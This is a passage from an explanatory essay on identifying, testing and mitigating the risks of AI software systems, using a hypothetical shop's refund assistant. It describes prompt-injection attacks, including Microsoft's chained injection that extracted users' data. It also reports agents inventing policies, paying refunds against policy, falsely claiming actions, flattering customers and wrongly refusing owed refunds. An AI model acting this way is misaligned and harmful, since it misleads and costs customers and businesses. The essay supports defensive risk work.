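# Risks of AI Software Systems: Finding Them, Benchmarking Them and Mitigating Them

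## What an AI software system is and why its risks differ from the model's

An AI software system is a complete application built around a foundation model, which is a large model that a developer trains on broad data so that many applications can reuse it. The foundation model is usually a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The application adds written instructions, a store of documents, filters, connections to databases and payment services, memory of earlier conversations, and ordinary code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a model as a program that processes inputs to predict, classify or generate something, and a system as one or more models combined with other components so that people can use it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety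 institute (Singapore AISI), compares the model to an engine and the system to the whole product. The public uses the whole product, but the institute notes that a large share of evaluation research has looked at the model.

A hypothetical online shop has a refund assistant on its website. The assistant reads customers' messages, retrieves the refund policy, has access to order records, pays refunds and sends email. *It's a New Era for Agentic AI Risk* (Carter, 2026) describes companies that already let AI systems take charge of refunds and account changes. According to Fortune (2026), companies have so far kept customer-facing agents to lower-stakes inquiries. Refunding one pair of headphones probably counts as lower-stakes, but refunding a few thousand would not.

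### One request, from message to reply

Suppose a customer writes that the headphones she bought five weeks ago have stopped working and that she wants her money back.

1. Her message arrives through the chat window, and the shop's code attaches the account she has logged into.
2. A search component, the retriever, looks through the shop's policy documents and returns the passages closest to her message. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
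3. The scaffold, which is the code and prompts that surround the model, assembles one long text: the shop's standing instructions, the policy passages, her order record, the conversation so far and her message.
4. The model receives that text, the prompt, and produces more text.
5. This time the output is a tool call, a structured request that makes other software act. It asks the payment software to refund $80 on her order.
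6. A guardrail checks the request before any money moves. Here it is a few lines of ordinary code, which confirm that the order belongs to her account and that the sum does not exceed what she paid. Anything above $100 waits for an employee.
7. The payment software confirms the refund. The scaffold adds the confirmation to the prompt and runs the model again, and the new output goes to the customer as a reply, with a copy by email.

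The model is one of several components in the system. It has access to the warehouse, the bank and the policy only through the text that the scaffold assembles. So the assistant can pay a wrong refund even when the model works correctly. The retriever may return last year's policy, or the order record may be out of date. The guardrail above checks the refund amount but not the date of purchase.

### The vocabulary of risk and of testing

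A harm is damage to a person, an organisation or society. For example, the shop might pay out $80 it did not owe, or a customer might not receive $80 the shop owed her.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Suppose the document store still holds last year's policy and the assistant may pay small refunds without anyone's approval. This may cause no loss for months, until a customer asks about an item on which the old and new policies differ. Bengio, Clare and colleagues count any event or activity that could cause harm as a hazard, while Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, follow safety engineers in using the word only for system states that precede a loss. The engineers' sense is more useful to a builder, who can look for a bad state and remove it before it leads to a loss.

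Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. If the stale policy leads to one wrong refund in every 500 conversations, at an average of $60 (both figures are made up), the expected loss is 12 cents a conversation. A shop could accept that loss, but not a system that emails the whole customer list to a stranger, even in one conversation in a million. The shop would learn little about that danger from the average loss per conversation.

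A benchmark is a repeatable set of tests with a fixed environment and a fixed scoring rule. A benchmark for the assistant might consist of 200 scripted conversations run against a copy of the shop's database. The assistant passes a conversation if the ledger at the end shows exactly the refunds that the policy allows. A mitigation is a change that lowers a risk, such as a line in the guardrail that compares the purchase date with the refund period. Some risk will remain after the change, and this is called the residual risk. For example, the date check doesn't address the case of a customer who broke the headphones herself.

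The terms for testing are less settled, because AI researchers, software engineers and people who work on governance use them differently. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed common definitions. Evaluation, the broadest term, covers any assessment against criteria, whether or not anyone runs the software. Testing means running it on test cases that each specify the inputs, the procedure and the expected outcome. Verification confirms that a system meets its written requirements, and validation confirms that it meets its users' intended uses and expectations. Suppose a shop's specification requires its assistant to refuse every refund after 30 days, but the law gives buyers of faulty goods longer. An assistant that refuses such a buyer on day 35 passes verification but fails validation. Machine-learning researchers also use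 "validation" to mean checking a newly trained model against a separate dataset, so a shop should ask what a supplier means by a validated model.

Xia and colleagues separate evaluation of components from evaluation of the system. For example, a good score for the model that recognises objects during parking does not make a car safe, since the car must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles. Their definition of system evaluation includes risk and impact assessment, while their definition of model evaluation leaves both out, although their taxonomy includes a model's own risks. They also reserve "benchmark" for public datasets and metrics, which would make the shop's 200 private conversations a test suite, but the looser sense is more convenient for a single shop. The framework provides terms and a way to organise evaluation, but no experiment supports it. It also excludes how the AI components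 fit together with the ordinary software, where many of the refund assistant's problems are likely to start.

### One weakness in three products

Language models sometimes produce false statements as fluently as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. Singapore AISI traces this failure from the model alone to more specialised products. In a general chat product, it may appear as an invented historical fact, such as a wrong date for a treaty, which the reader might look up.

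In a support bot, the same weakness can produce an invented refund policy that customers then act on. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, illustrates the consequences. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and awarded $650.88 in damages. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular,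 but it does show that a company can be held liable when its system misstates a policy.

A false answer can also originate outside the model. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer a price of $69.50 for 24 rolls, a typo for 48. The company suspended its AI agent after the agent confirmed the error as a real price rise.

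If the system has a payment tool, a false statement can lead it to pay a wrong refund. Digital Today relays an account by Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. The account is second-hand and doesn't name the firm, so it shows only that people in the industry report such failures, not how common they are. Singapore AISI lists other system-level failures, including falsely claiming to have taken an action.

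The model may have the same weakness in all three products, but the severity of an error depends on what each product permits the model to do. Without the payment tool, the refund assistant could give a wrong reply but not issue a wrong refund. The likelihood of an error also changes with the information the model is given. A test on historical facts measures how often a model errs when answering from memory, whereas the refund assistant's model has policy text in its prompt, which should help if it is the right text and mislead if it is not. The score for historical facts therefore doesn't show how likely or how severe the refund assistant's errors are.

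### How far safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) generalized this sort of observation. They argue that whether text does harm usually depends on what someone does with it. The model has only the text its user supplies, and a user with bad intentions will leave out the incriminating part, so the model can't tell the harmful request from the harmless one. To make it refuse the harmful request, a developer must make it refuse the harmless one as well.

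Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask her to open an attachment, as many legitimate office emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would also have to refuse to write legitimate ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defence on the recipient's side, in mail scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

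When a customer writes that her parcel never arrived, the refund assistant's model can't tell from the message whether she is honest, because a dishonest customer would type the same sentence. The shop can often supply the missing context, unlike the developer in the phishing case, where the phisher controls how he uses the model and can withhold whatever he likes. Because the shop controls its own system, it can fetch the courier's delivery record and put it in the prompt, or leave the decision to code that checks the record. The shop therefore also has reason to address the risk in the system rather than in the model.

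Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than their title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection (instructions placed in content that the system reads, which the model follows as if its user had given them). They also allow exceptions within misuse. They think it makes sense to train a model to refuse to make sexual images of children, because such images are wrong whatever anyone does with them. Reciting memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They first listed intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still see a use for red teaming, the deliberate search for a model's failures, mostly as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

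For accidents, the stronger case comes from safety engineering. Kroll and colleagues describe safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how components interact, and they stress that accidents happen even when no component has failed. Suppose an employee at the shop refunds an order by phone at eleven in the morning. The order database updates only overnight, as specified. At two that afternoon the customer, unsure whether the phone call worked, asks the assistant, which sees the order listed as unrefunded and refunds it again. Every part has done what its designer intended, and no test of the model would have found the fault. Kroll and colleagues consider good model scores necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety. They also define the system more broadly than most engineers would, including the people who review, approve and buy the technology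 and the incentives they work under.

One of their historical cases shows the risk of applying evidence about a component from one system to another without accounting for the differences. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker aircraft. The airliner's version differed in important ways, but nobody told the pilots about the differences, and fatal accidents followed.

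Some dangers, however, do come from the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information about making pathogens was readily available online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. The first half of that argument looks weaker now. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that general-purpose AI can supply expert-level laboratory instructions, and that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. They also say it is difficult to assess how much the practical obstacles still hold novices back. Any system built on a model with this knowledge may expose it, so the refund assistant, which doesn't need the knowledge, still gives the public another place to ask for it.

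A model's dispositions also carry over into the systems built on it. One example is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or validate the user even when the user is wrong. A sycophantic model may give in to a customer who wrongly insists that the policy allows 60 days, and it may do the same at every other shop that uses it, unless another part of the system prevents this. Open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, may be used without any shop or guardrail. The developer cannot recall such a model, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring. Testing at the model level also saves duplicated work, because a developer can test once for weapons knowledge on behalf of thousands of shops that have no expertise in the subject.

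Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, sensibly place some failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal and others in the scaffold, permissions and oversight around it. The level they name for each failure is its main location, though they do not claim it is the only cause. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) likewise proposes auditing whole systems to complement tests of models. The refund assistant needs both, because the shop cannot retrain the model or tell from its scores whether the ledger will balance.

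### From a list of risks to a second round of tests

Work on such a system naturally starts with identifying the risks of this particular assistant. For each risk, the shop describes the hazard, the conditions under which it turns into harm, and who bears the harm. The shop can then check whether and how each risk has already been measured. The developer may have tested for weapons knowledge, for example. For other risks, the only score comes from the model alone, and that score may change once the model is placed in a scaffold. This leaves a shorter list of risks that nobody has yet measured in a way the shop can trust.

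Those are the risks that need new tests. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to use the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, but in an environment isolated from live services, so that a test refund moves no real money. Building the tests produces cases that anyone at the shop can rerun and a grader, which is the rule, person or model that decides whether the assistant passed. Scoring produces an estimate of how often each failure occurs and how bad it is, along with logs that show where the failure began. Mitigation depends on both, because the shop has to decide what to fix first and where to fix it. If customer data leaks during a tool call, the tool's safeguards need repair, but an output filter may be enough for a leak in the final reply.

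Mitigation changes the system, so the old scores no longer apply and the shop must test again. It uses the original cases and also honest refund requests, because the easiest way to prevent wrong refunds is to stop paying refunds. The new scores give an estimate of the residual risk, and somebody at the shop must either accept that risk or send the system back for more work. Singapore AISI makes an exception for failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, which it says evaluators should have fixed and retested until they are gone. An accepted result does not last indefinitely. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, while AI systems keep changing through retraining, fresh data and new tools. If the shop lets its assistant issue gift vouchers as well as refunds, it needs to write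 a new list of risks.

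## Listing the risks of a particular system

A team needs a description of a system before it can list the system's risks. For the refund assistant, a page or two may be enough. The description covers each component, the text that reaches it and what it can change. It also covers who uses the assistant and who else the assistant affects, such as a customer whose order is in the database but who has never opened the chat. The team can then look for risks in published catalogues and records of past incidents, and through red teaming, where people or programs try to make the system fail.

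### What a catalogue is built around

Suppose the assistant gives one customer another customer's home address. Where a catalogue places this failure depends on how the catalogue sorts risks.

*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks by the part of the system they belong to. It uses four modules: an input module that receives and filters prompts, the language model, a toolchain of software libraries, hardware and external tools, and an output module that checks replies. Under these it lists 12 risks and 44 narrower topics. For example, it traces privacy leaks to three of the modules. Depending on the module, developers can harden the system against hostile prompts, train the model to protect private data, or repair the faulty tool. The paper also mentions that ChatGPT once leaked users' chat histories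 because of a flaw in an open-source library for the Redis database, which no test of the model would have caught. Sorting risks this way helps engineers see where to look, but the taxonomy has no separate module for a retriever or for memory, so a team would have to add both.

IBM's AI Risk Atlas sorts risks by type. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes four groups: risks in the training data, risks at inference (when the model processes an input), risks in the output, and non-technical risks, such as those of governance and compliance. An address that the model memorised in training would probably belong to a different group from one that the scaffold had just put into the prompt.

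The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open community of security specialists, builds its lists around security weaknesses. Its best-known list is the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order of the 2026 edition. Prompt injection is first, and disclosure of sensitive information, which covers the leaked address, is second. Excessive agency is third and means that a system has more tools or permissions than its job needs. The next four are supply-chain risks, poisoned data and models, unbounded consumption (requests that run up computing costs) and misinformation. The last three are exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the index that a retriever searches, and careless handling of the model's output by other software. The project also keeps a list for agentic applications, which act through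 tools. BriefGlance's *OWASP Expands AI Security Playbook for Autonomous Agentic Systems* reports that this list includes hijacked agent behaviour and tool misuse. The shop should read both lists because its refund assistant pays money and sends email.

None of the ten headings in the language-model list mentions bias or refusing a customer a refund they are owed. A shop that used only this list would learn how an attacker might take its money but could easily overlook customers it treats unfairly.

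### From a catalogue to one use

Risk catalogues have from ten to thousands of entries, and researchers have built benchmarks for many of these risks. Piorkowski and colleagues found little guidance for the step in between, deciding which risks matter for a particular use. Hallucination, for example, matters a great deal when a model summarises search results but perhaps not at all when it helps a novelist brainstorm. This question hardly arose when developers trained a separate model for each problem, such as approving loans, because governing the model also meant governing its use. A foundation model has many uses, so someone has to consider the risks of each one separately.

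They divide an application into six "entities". The use case is the broad domain, such as hiring, and the use is the specific problem, such as analysing videos of job interviews. The context covers who uses the model and where its output goes. The other three are the data, the model and the prompt. They then set four requirements for any method of identifying risks:

1. It should cover the risks of every entity. A shop that later builds a second assistant on the same model can then keep its notes on the model and reassess only the use and the context.
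2. The use should decide which risks are relevant.
3. Each risk should map to the entities that contribute to it and to the stage of development at which somebody can judge it. A product owner knows the customers, for example, while a data scientist can read the model's documentation.
4. People who know little about AI risks should be able to follow the method.

To try this out, Piorkowski and colleagues took five risks from the Atlas: hallucination, toxic output, prompt injection, restrictions on the model's use, and personal information in data. They asked five AI risk researchers, one of them a co-author, under what conditions each risk might be relevant. The panel supplied 14 conditions, which the team turned into questions and sorted into three questionnaires, one for defining the use, one for acquiring the model and one for combining the two.

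Their worked example covers three of the five risks for a question-answering agent in a tourist attraction's visitor centre. The project owner first gives open-ended answers about the problem and the people involved, then says whether the input will include content from people, whether users could include malicious outsiders, and whether those outsiders could send inputs and see the output. All three answers are yes, so the method flags prompt injection as a potential risk. Next, a data scientist checks whether the model's developer screened the training data for hateful content and removed what it found. If the documentation doesn't cover this, Piorkowski and colleagues would still flag toxic output, because nothing shows that the risk is absent, though they leave that decision to the organisation. The last question is whether the model's terms permit the use. Reviewers then use the open-ended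 answers to decide which potential risks are relevant.

For the refund assistant, all three answers would also be yes, so the shop would list prompt injection. But the method fits the assistant less well than it fits the visitor centre, because tools are not among the six entities. The payment tool, the shop's most dangerous component, would come up only if somebody mentioned it in an open-ended answer.

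The question about seeing the output is also too narrow. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant shows the user a malicious link. The scammer never sees the summary, so a project owner would truthfully answer no, and the questionnaire might miss the risk. Piorkowski and colleagues call their design a candidate solution and report no trial with product teams, so nobody yet knows whether the questionnaires find more risks than an hour's meeting would.

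### Writing a list for one organisation

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, describes how an organisation can write its own taxonomy of risks. The organisation first gathers risks from published frameworks and from the laws that apply to it. It then considers how each risk would appear in its own applications and whether it could accept that risk. For example, a maker of aerospace parts may worry much more about false technical answers than about hateful content, while the maker of a companion chatbot may have the opposite priorities. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff then check the draft for gaps.

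Goh and colleagues want to keep the list short enough to use, so they would split a risk only where the parts need different mitigations. By this rule, the shop should list "wrong refund because the policy is out of date" separately from "wrong refund because the customer lied", since it would fix the first by updating the policy in the document store and the second by checking the courier's records. Goh and colleagues also advise teams to stick to concrete, present-day harms, which is practical for a busy team but steers it away from harms that nobody has seen yet.

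GovTech's own taxonomy has three categories. Undesirable content includes hate speech and insults. Specialised advice covers legal, financial and medical matters, on which people may trust a government chatbot too readily. The third category is political content, included because the public service must remain apolitical. Some entries have severity levels, so a derogatory stereotype ranks below a call for violence. The agency tested two public-facing chatbots against the taxonomy before release, using 1,600 plain prompts and 33,600 variants that put those prompts into known attack templates. Goh and colleagues say the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to address them, but do not publish scores or say what the risks were. They caution that a perfect score would not mean zero risk, and that a poor one need not rule out release if other measures, such as requiring users to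 log in, deter attacks.

All three categories concern what a chatbot writes. A shop that copied the list would check whether its assistant discusses elections, but would have no entry for paying the wrong person. Goh and colleagues would object to such copying. They give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner may not want it to respond to messages about self-harm, because of liability, even if the reply would be safe and kind. A general-purpose safety filter would allow that reply. Each entry also needs to name who is harmed, since a refusal that protects the shop may leave a desperate customer worse off.

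### What past incidents add

The shop will learn more from past incidents by looking for the conditions behind each failure than by looking only for products like its own. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's policy page, so the shop can check where two of its own texts might disagree. Piorkowski and colleagues also cite a support agent at Cursor, which makes a code editor. The agent invented a policy, and the company apologised. Comparing documents would not have helped there, because no document contained the policy.

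Incident records leave out whatever nobody noticed or reported. For the 2026 language-model list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents, and the two did not always match. Prompt injection stayed in first place despite few incidents (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*), while misinformation ranks seventh despite being among the top threats by number of incidents. One possible reason is that injections are harder to notice. A customer who is told an invented policy complains, but a successful injection may look like an ordinary mistake in the logs. A ranking by incident counts would then understate attacks that are hard to see, though security experts may also overrate the attacks they discuss every day.

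ReversingLabs reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury, the technology chief of Zenity, a company that supports the project, says it is the risk on which expert opinion most clearly matches the incident record. The shop has good reason to take this risk seriously because its assistant can make payments and send email.

### What red teaming finds that lists miss

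In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, argue that too much red teaming looks for abstract harms in a model on its own. They distinguish the model from the product (roughly, the refund assistant as the shop would install it) and from the system (the product together with its users, staff and monitoring). They point out that a safe model can become dangerous once it has a payment tool. Harmless steps can also cause harm in combination. Saving a sensitive image and sending an email may each be fine, but emailing that image to the wrong person is not.

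Scale AI's red-teaming roadmap recommends that red teams start from the product's own safety specification, with a clear test of what counts as a breach. "Financial misuse" is too vague to test, but "the assistant pays a refund that the policy forbids" is specific enough. The roadmap also recommends a realistic threat model, which describes who the attackers are, what they want and what resources they have. The shop's typical attacker is probably a customer with an account who wants $80 and has an evening to spare. He can try again over many messages, and models trained to resist a single hostile message often comply over a longer conversation. But the shop can ban him, so an attack that needs ten thousand attempts is a smaller worry. Scale AI's summary of the roadmap adds that testers should also attack the monitoring, by trying to finish a harmful task without setting off an alarm.

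The roadmap is a position paper. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more experience, since Microsoft's red team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. They advise starting with the harm and working backwards to its possible causes. The shop would start with the harm of paying out money it does not owe, then ask which messages, documents or software faults could lead to it.

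In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a little-used language to discover the names of a system's internal functions. The team then used another injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and running the script extracted users' private data. Each step is a familiar type of attack, but the team could not have learned from any catalogue that the steps would work together in that product.

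Another finding had little to do with AI. A video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media tool, and an attacker could upload a crafted file to reach the service's internal resources. Someone who read OWASP's supply-chain entry might have thought to check for old components, but they would have had to examine the software to learn that this one was outdated.

Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users, including people in distress. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. Red teams can also explore harms that no benchmark covers. When newer models seemed more persuasive, the team tested what one could do by connecting it to speech software to build an automated telephone-style scammer.

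These are case studies by a team describing its own work, and they don't report how many of the findings a good checklist would have missed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities but not complete, and as especially difficult where several AI agents interact. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) warns that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". If the shop's testers find nothing, their report is of little use unless it records what they tried and for how long.

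### The refund assistant's list

The list below is for a hypothetical shop whose assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month. "Often" means a new episode begins at least monthly, "sometimes" at least yearly, and "rarely" less than yearly. Severity covers everything lost before the shop notices. Low means under $1,000, medium means $1,000 or more, and high means harm that a refund cannot repair. The shop ranks risks by severity, then by likelihood, and lists ties in no particular order.

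| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reveals other customers' addresses or orders | Rarely | High | It has access to order records and can send email, which nobody can recall. |
| An outsider enters the shop's network through a flaw in ordinary software | Rarely | High | The chat window accepts input from the public, and old components may go unpatched. |
| The assistant responds badly to a customer who mentions self-harm | Rarely | High | Nobody designed it for such a conversation, but a customer may start one. |
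| The assistant refuses refunds that customers are owed | Often | Medium | Customers who give up leave no trace in the accounts, so this can continue for months. |
| Instructions in a message lead the assistant to pay refunds against policy | Sometimes | Medium | Code limits each refund but not how many customers use the same trick. |
| The assistant pays refunds under last year's policy | Sometimes | Medium | The guardrail does not check purchase dates, so small errors accumulate. |
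| A customer falsely says that a parcel never arrived | Often | Low | Employees hear the same lie, and the courier's records expose many of them. |
| The assistant repeats a refund that an employee has already paid | Sometimes | Low | The order database updates only overnight. |

The leaked addresses and the injected instructions are easy to find in the catalogues, and Microsoft's cases suggest the outdated software and the distressed customer. The repeated refund is harder to find in any of the three sources because every component works as designed. Finding it requires analyzing how the components interact.

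The likelihoods are guesses, and using them in a calculation does not make them more accurate. If the shop scored both scales from 1 to 3 and multiplied, the leaked addresses (1 × 3) and the false parcel claims (3 × 1) would each score 3, although a sensible manager would treat them differently. The literature contains little guidance on ranking risks. Piorkowski and colleagues put the relevance and priority of risks outside the scope of their paper, and Goh and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept.

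The shop can at least replace guesses with data where checking is quick. Nobody there knows how often the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, but an employee could reread 200 randomly chosen refusals in a day or two. If 6 were wrong, the error rate among refusals would be about 3 percent, and at 1,000 refusals a month the assistant would be wrongly denying refunds to about 30 customers.

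## Tracing how failures pass from one component to another

Some risks on the shop's list, such as the repeated refund that the overnight database update makes possible, involve more than one component. To find such risks in advance, the shop has to follow information and decisions from one component to the next.

### How reasonable steps add up to harm

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh, uses "cascade" to mean the process in which components interact through their inputs and outputs, so that each one changes what the next one receives. Its example is a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee types that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the combined text as a crisis, which brings in an intervention plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic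 reply to match. The company now has a formal report on an employee who may only have had a bad week, although each step was defensible given the one before.

Neumann and Singh look at cascades from two viewpoints. In the component viewpoint, they ask what each part does to the data or the model. A part may add information, change the model's behaviour, bring in the user's own history, remove something or change the format, and these effects can strengthen or cancel one another. Suppose the refund assistant's retriever finds the right policy page, which has an exception for faulty goods in its last paragraph. The scaffold shortens long passages to save money, so it cuts the exception. The model correctly applies the text it receives and refuses a refund to a customer whose headphones broke. Testing the retriever alone would not reveal this failure, because it found the right page.

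The stakeholder viewpoint covers who controls each part and who can observe it. The model's developer, the shop, its software contractor and the courier each manage one piece of the refund assistant, and usually nobody can inspect all of it. If the courier starts marking parcels as "delivered" when they reach a pickup point, the assistant may start refusing honest claims even though nobody at the shop has changed anything. It may also be unclear who should fix the problem and who should compensate the customers.

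The chain of suppliers can be long. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) traced the parts of 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and software. The applications used 8,862 software libraries, 2,773 of which were present only because another library needed them. Commercial products may differ, since many applications on the site are demonstrations, but a shop that uses an AI application could easily depend on software that nobody there has heard of.

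Neumann and Singh add that even testing the whole application can reveal that something went wrong but often not why. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often cascades cause harm. It leaves the method for tracing them to future research, which it suggests could borrow from systems theory.

### Working backwards from a loss

Safety engineers already have a method for tracing how failures pass between components, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which was developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Controllers, which can be people or software, act to keep a system within safe limits, and they need accurate feedback to choose the right actions.

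The analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes that someone with a stake in the system would not accept. For the refund assistant, the shop might pay money it does not owe, a customer might not get money she is owed, or a stranger might learn where a customer lives. *E-LENS* (2025) notes that losses in STPA can include fairness and reputation as well as assets, so failing to refund a customer counts as a loss even if it costs the shop nothing.

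Next, the analyst works out who controls what, and on what information.

| Controller | Actions | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets the policy, sets the $100 limit, suspends the assistant | Monthly accounts and complaints |
| Employee | Refunds orders by phone, approves refunds above $100 | Order database, the assistant's request |
| Model | Requests refunds, writes replies, sends email | Its prompt, which includes a record from the order database |
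| Guardrail | Passes, blocks or holds a request | The request, order database |

The last column shows that the guardrail and the model it is supposed to check both depend on the same order database, which can be a day out of date. If the record omits this morning's refund, the guardrail will pass the second payment for the same reason the model requested it.

The analyst then takes each action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For paying a refund, these might be:

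- Given when wrong: the assistant refunds headphones that an employee refunded that morning.
- Not given when needed: the assistant refuses a customer whose headphones failed within the refund period.
- Too early or too late: the assistant pays before the returned parcel arrives, or after the customer has given up waiting and recovered the money through her bank.
- Too long or too short: an employee's approval of one refund stays valid for the whole conversation, and the assistant uses it for another.

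A team focused mainly on fraud might never list the harm to a customer who is refused. STPA requires the team to consider this harm, because every action gets a "not given" entry.

The next step is to look for causes of the repeated refund besides the overnight update. For example, the payment software might issue the refund but fail to confirm it in time, so the scaffold treats the payment as failed and sends the request again. A faster database would not prevent that, so the shop's safety requirement should rule out repeated refunds whatever their cause.

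*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a simple method in which the analyst inverts the hazard to get a state the system must not enter, then adds an "if-then" rule for what should happen if it enters that state anyway. For the shop, the total refunded on an item must never exceed its price. If it does, the shop must find out the same day and stop further refunds on that order.

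### STPA on language-model systems

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a small agent that can list calendar events, change them and send email. In its example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent emails a colleague the reason. The private information is disclosed even though there is no attacker and all three tools work as designed.

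Their version starts with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy and the colleagues value timely notice, so a leak and a late email both count as losses. The researchers derived two requirements from these losses. Notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell all invitees about a change. A model might interpret such sentences differently from one day to the next, so the researchers turned them into rules that software can check. For example, a call to the email tool must exclude any data that is private to someone other than the recipient.

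They then built a formal model of the agent, its tools and the rules, and used a program to search every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. These results are preliminary, since the search covered a mathematical description rather than a working agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If somebody labels the medical appointment as public, the rule will not stop the agent from sharing it.

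*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a language-model tool that performs STPA. The controllers in the study included the model, the software that validates its answers, the gate through which results leave the tool, and the engineer on call. The analysis produced 29 principles, each tied to a specific place in the code that enforces it. The dangers it looked for came from the tool around the model, so a newer model would not necessarily remove them.

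*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach more broadly by comparing agents with people. Human workers also make mistakes, and safety practitioners have long designed systems to account for those mistakes instead of relying on workers to be perfect. The comparison seems fair for the refund assistant, since the shop already limits what a new employee can refund without approval.

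### Starting from a broken part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the ways each component could fail and follows each failure forward to its effect on the system. Teams usually score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

FMEA suits some of the shop's risks well. In the retriever's row, an engineer would probably write "returns last year's policy", with wrong refunds as the effect. The repeated refund is harder to find with FMEA. In the order database's row, she would write "fails to update overnight", but the database did update on the day of the repeated refund. A good engineer could add "record up to a day old" as a failure, but only if she noticed that another component needs fresher data, and FMEA does not prompt her to look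 for this. A small shop might use FMEA for its document store and courier feed, and keep STPA, which is slower, for actions that move money or personal data.

### Following an attacker through the system

Attacks need a somewhat different analysis, because attackers can choose the easiest route. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), Nagaraja and Bahsi studied a hypothetical healthcare assistant that connects a web application, patient records, outside tools and a language model. They drew one attack-defence tree for each of three goals an attacker might have, which were interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and cutting off access to those records. Each tree has the goal at the top and the steps that lead to it branching out below, with defences attached to the steps they make harder.

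Nagaraja and Bahsi divide each attack into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and execution, which uses it. To use prompt injection to interfere with treatment, an attacker must gain control of what reaches the model before delivering the harmful instruction. The tree lists five ways to gain that control, including taking over a clinician's account or computer.

They score each step with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Its exploitability formula is

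E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

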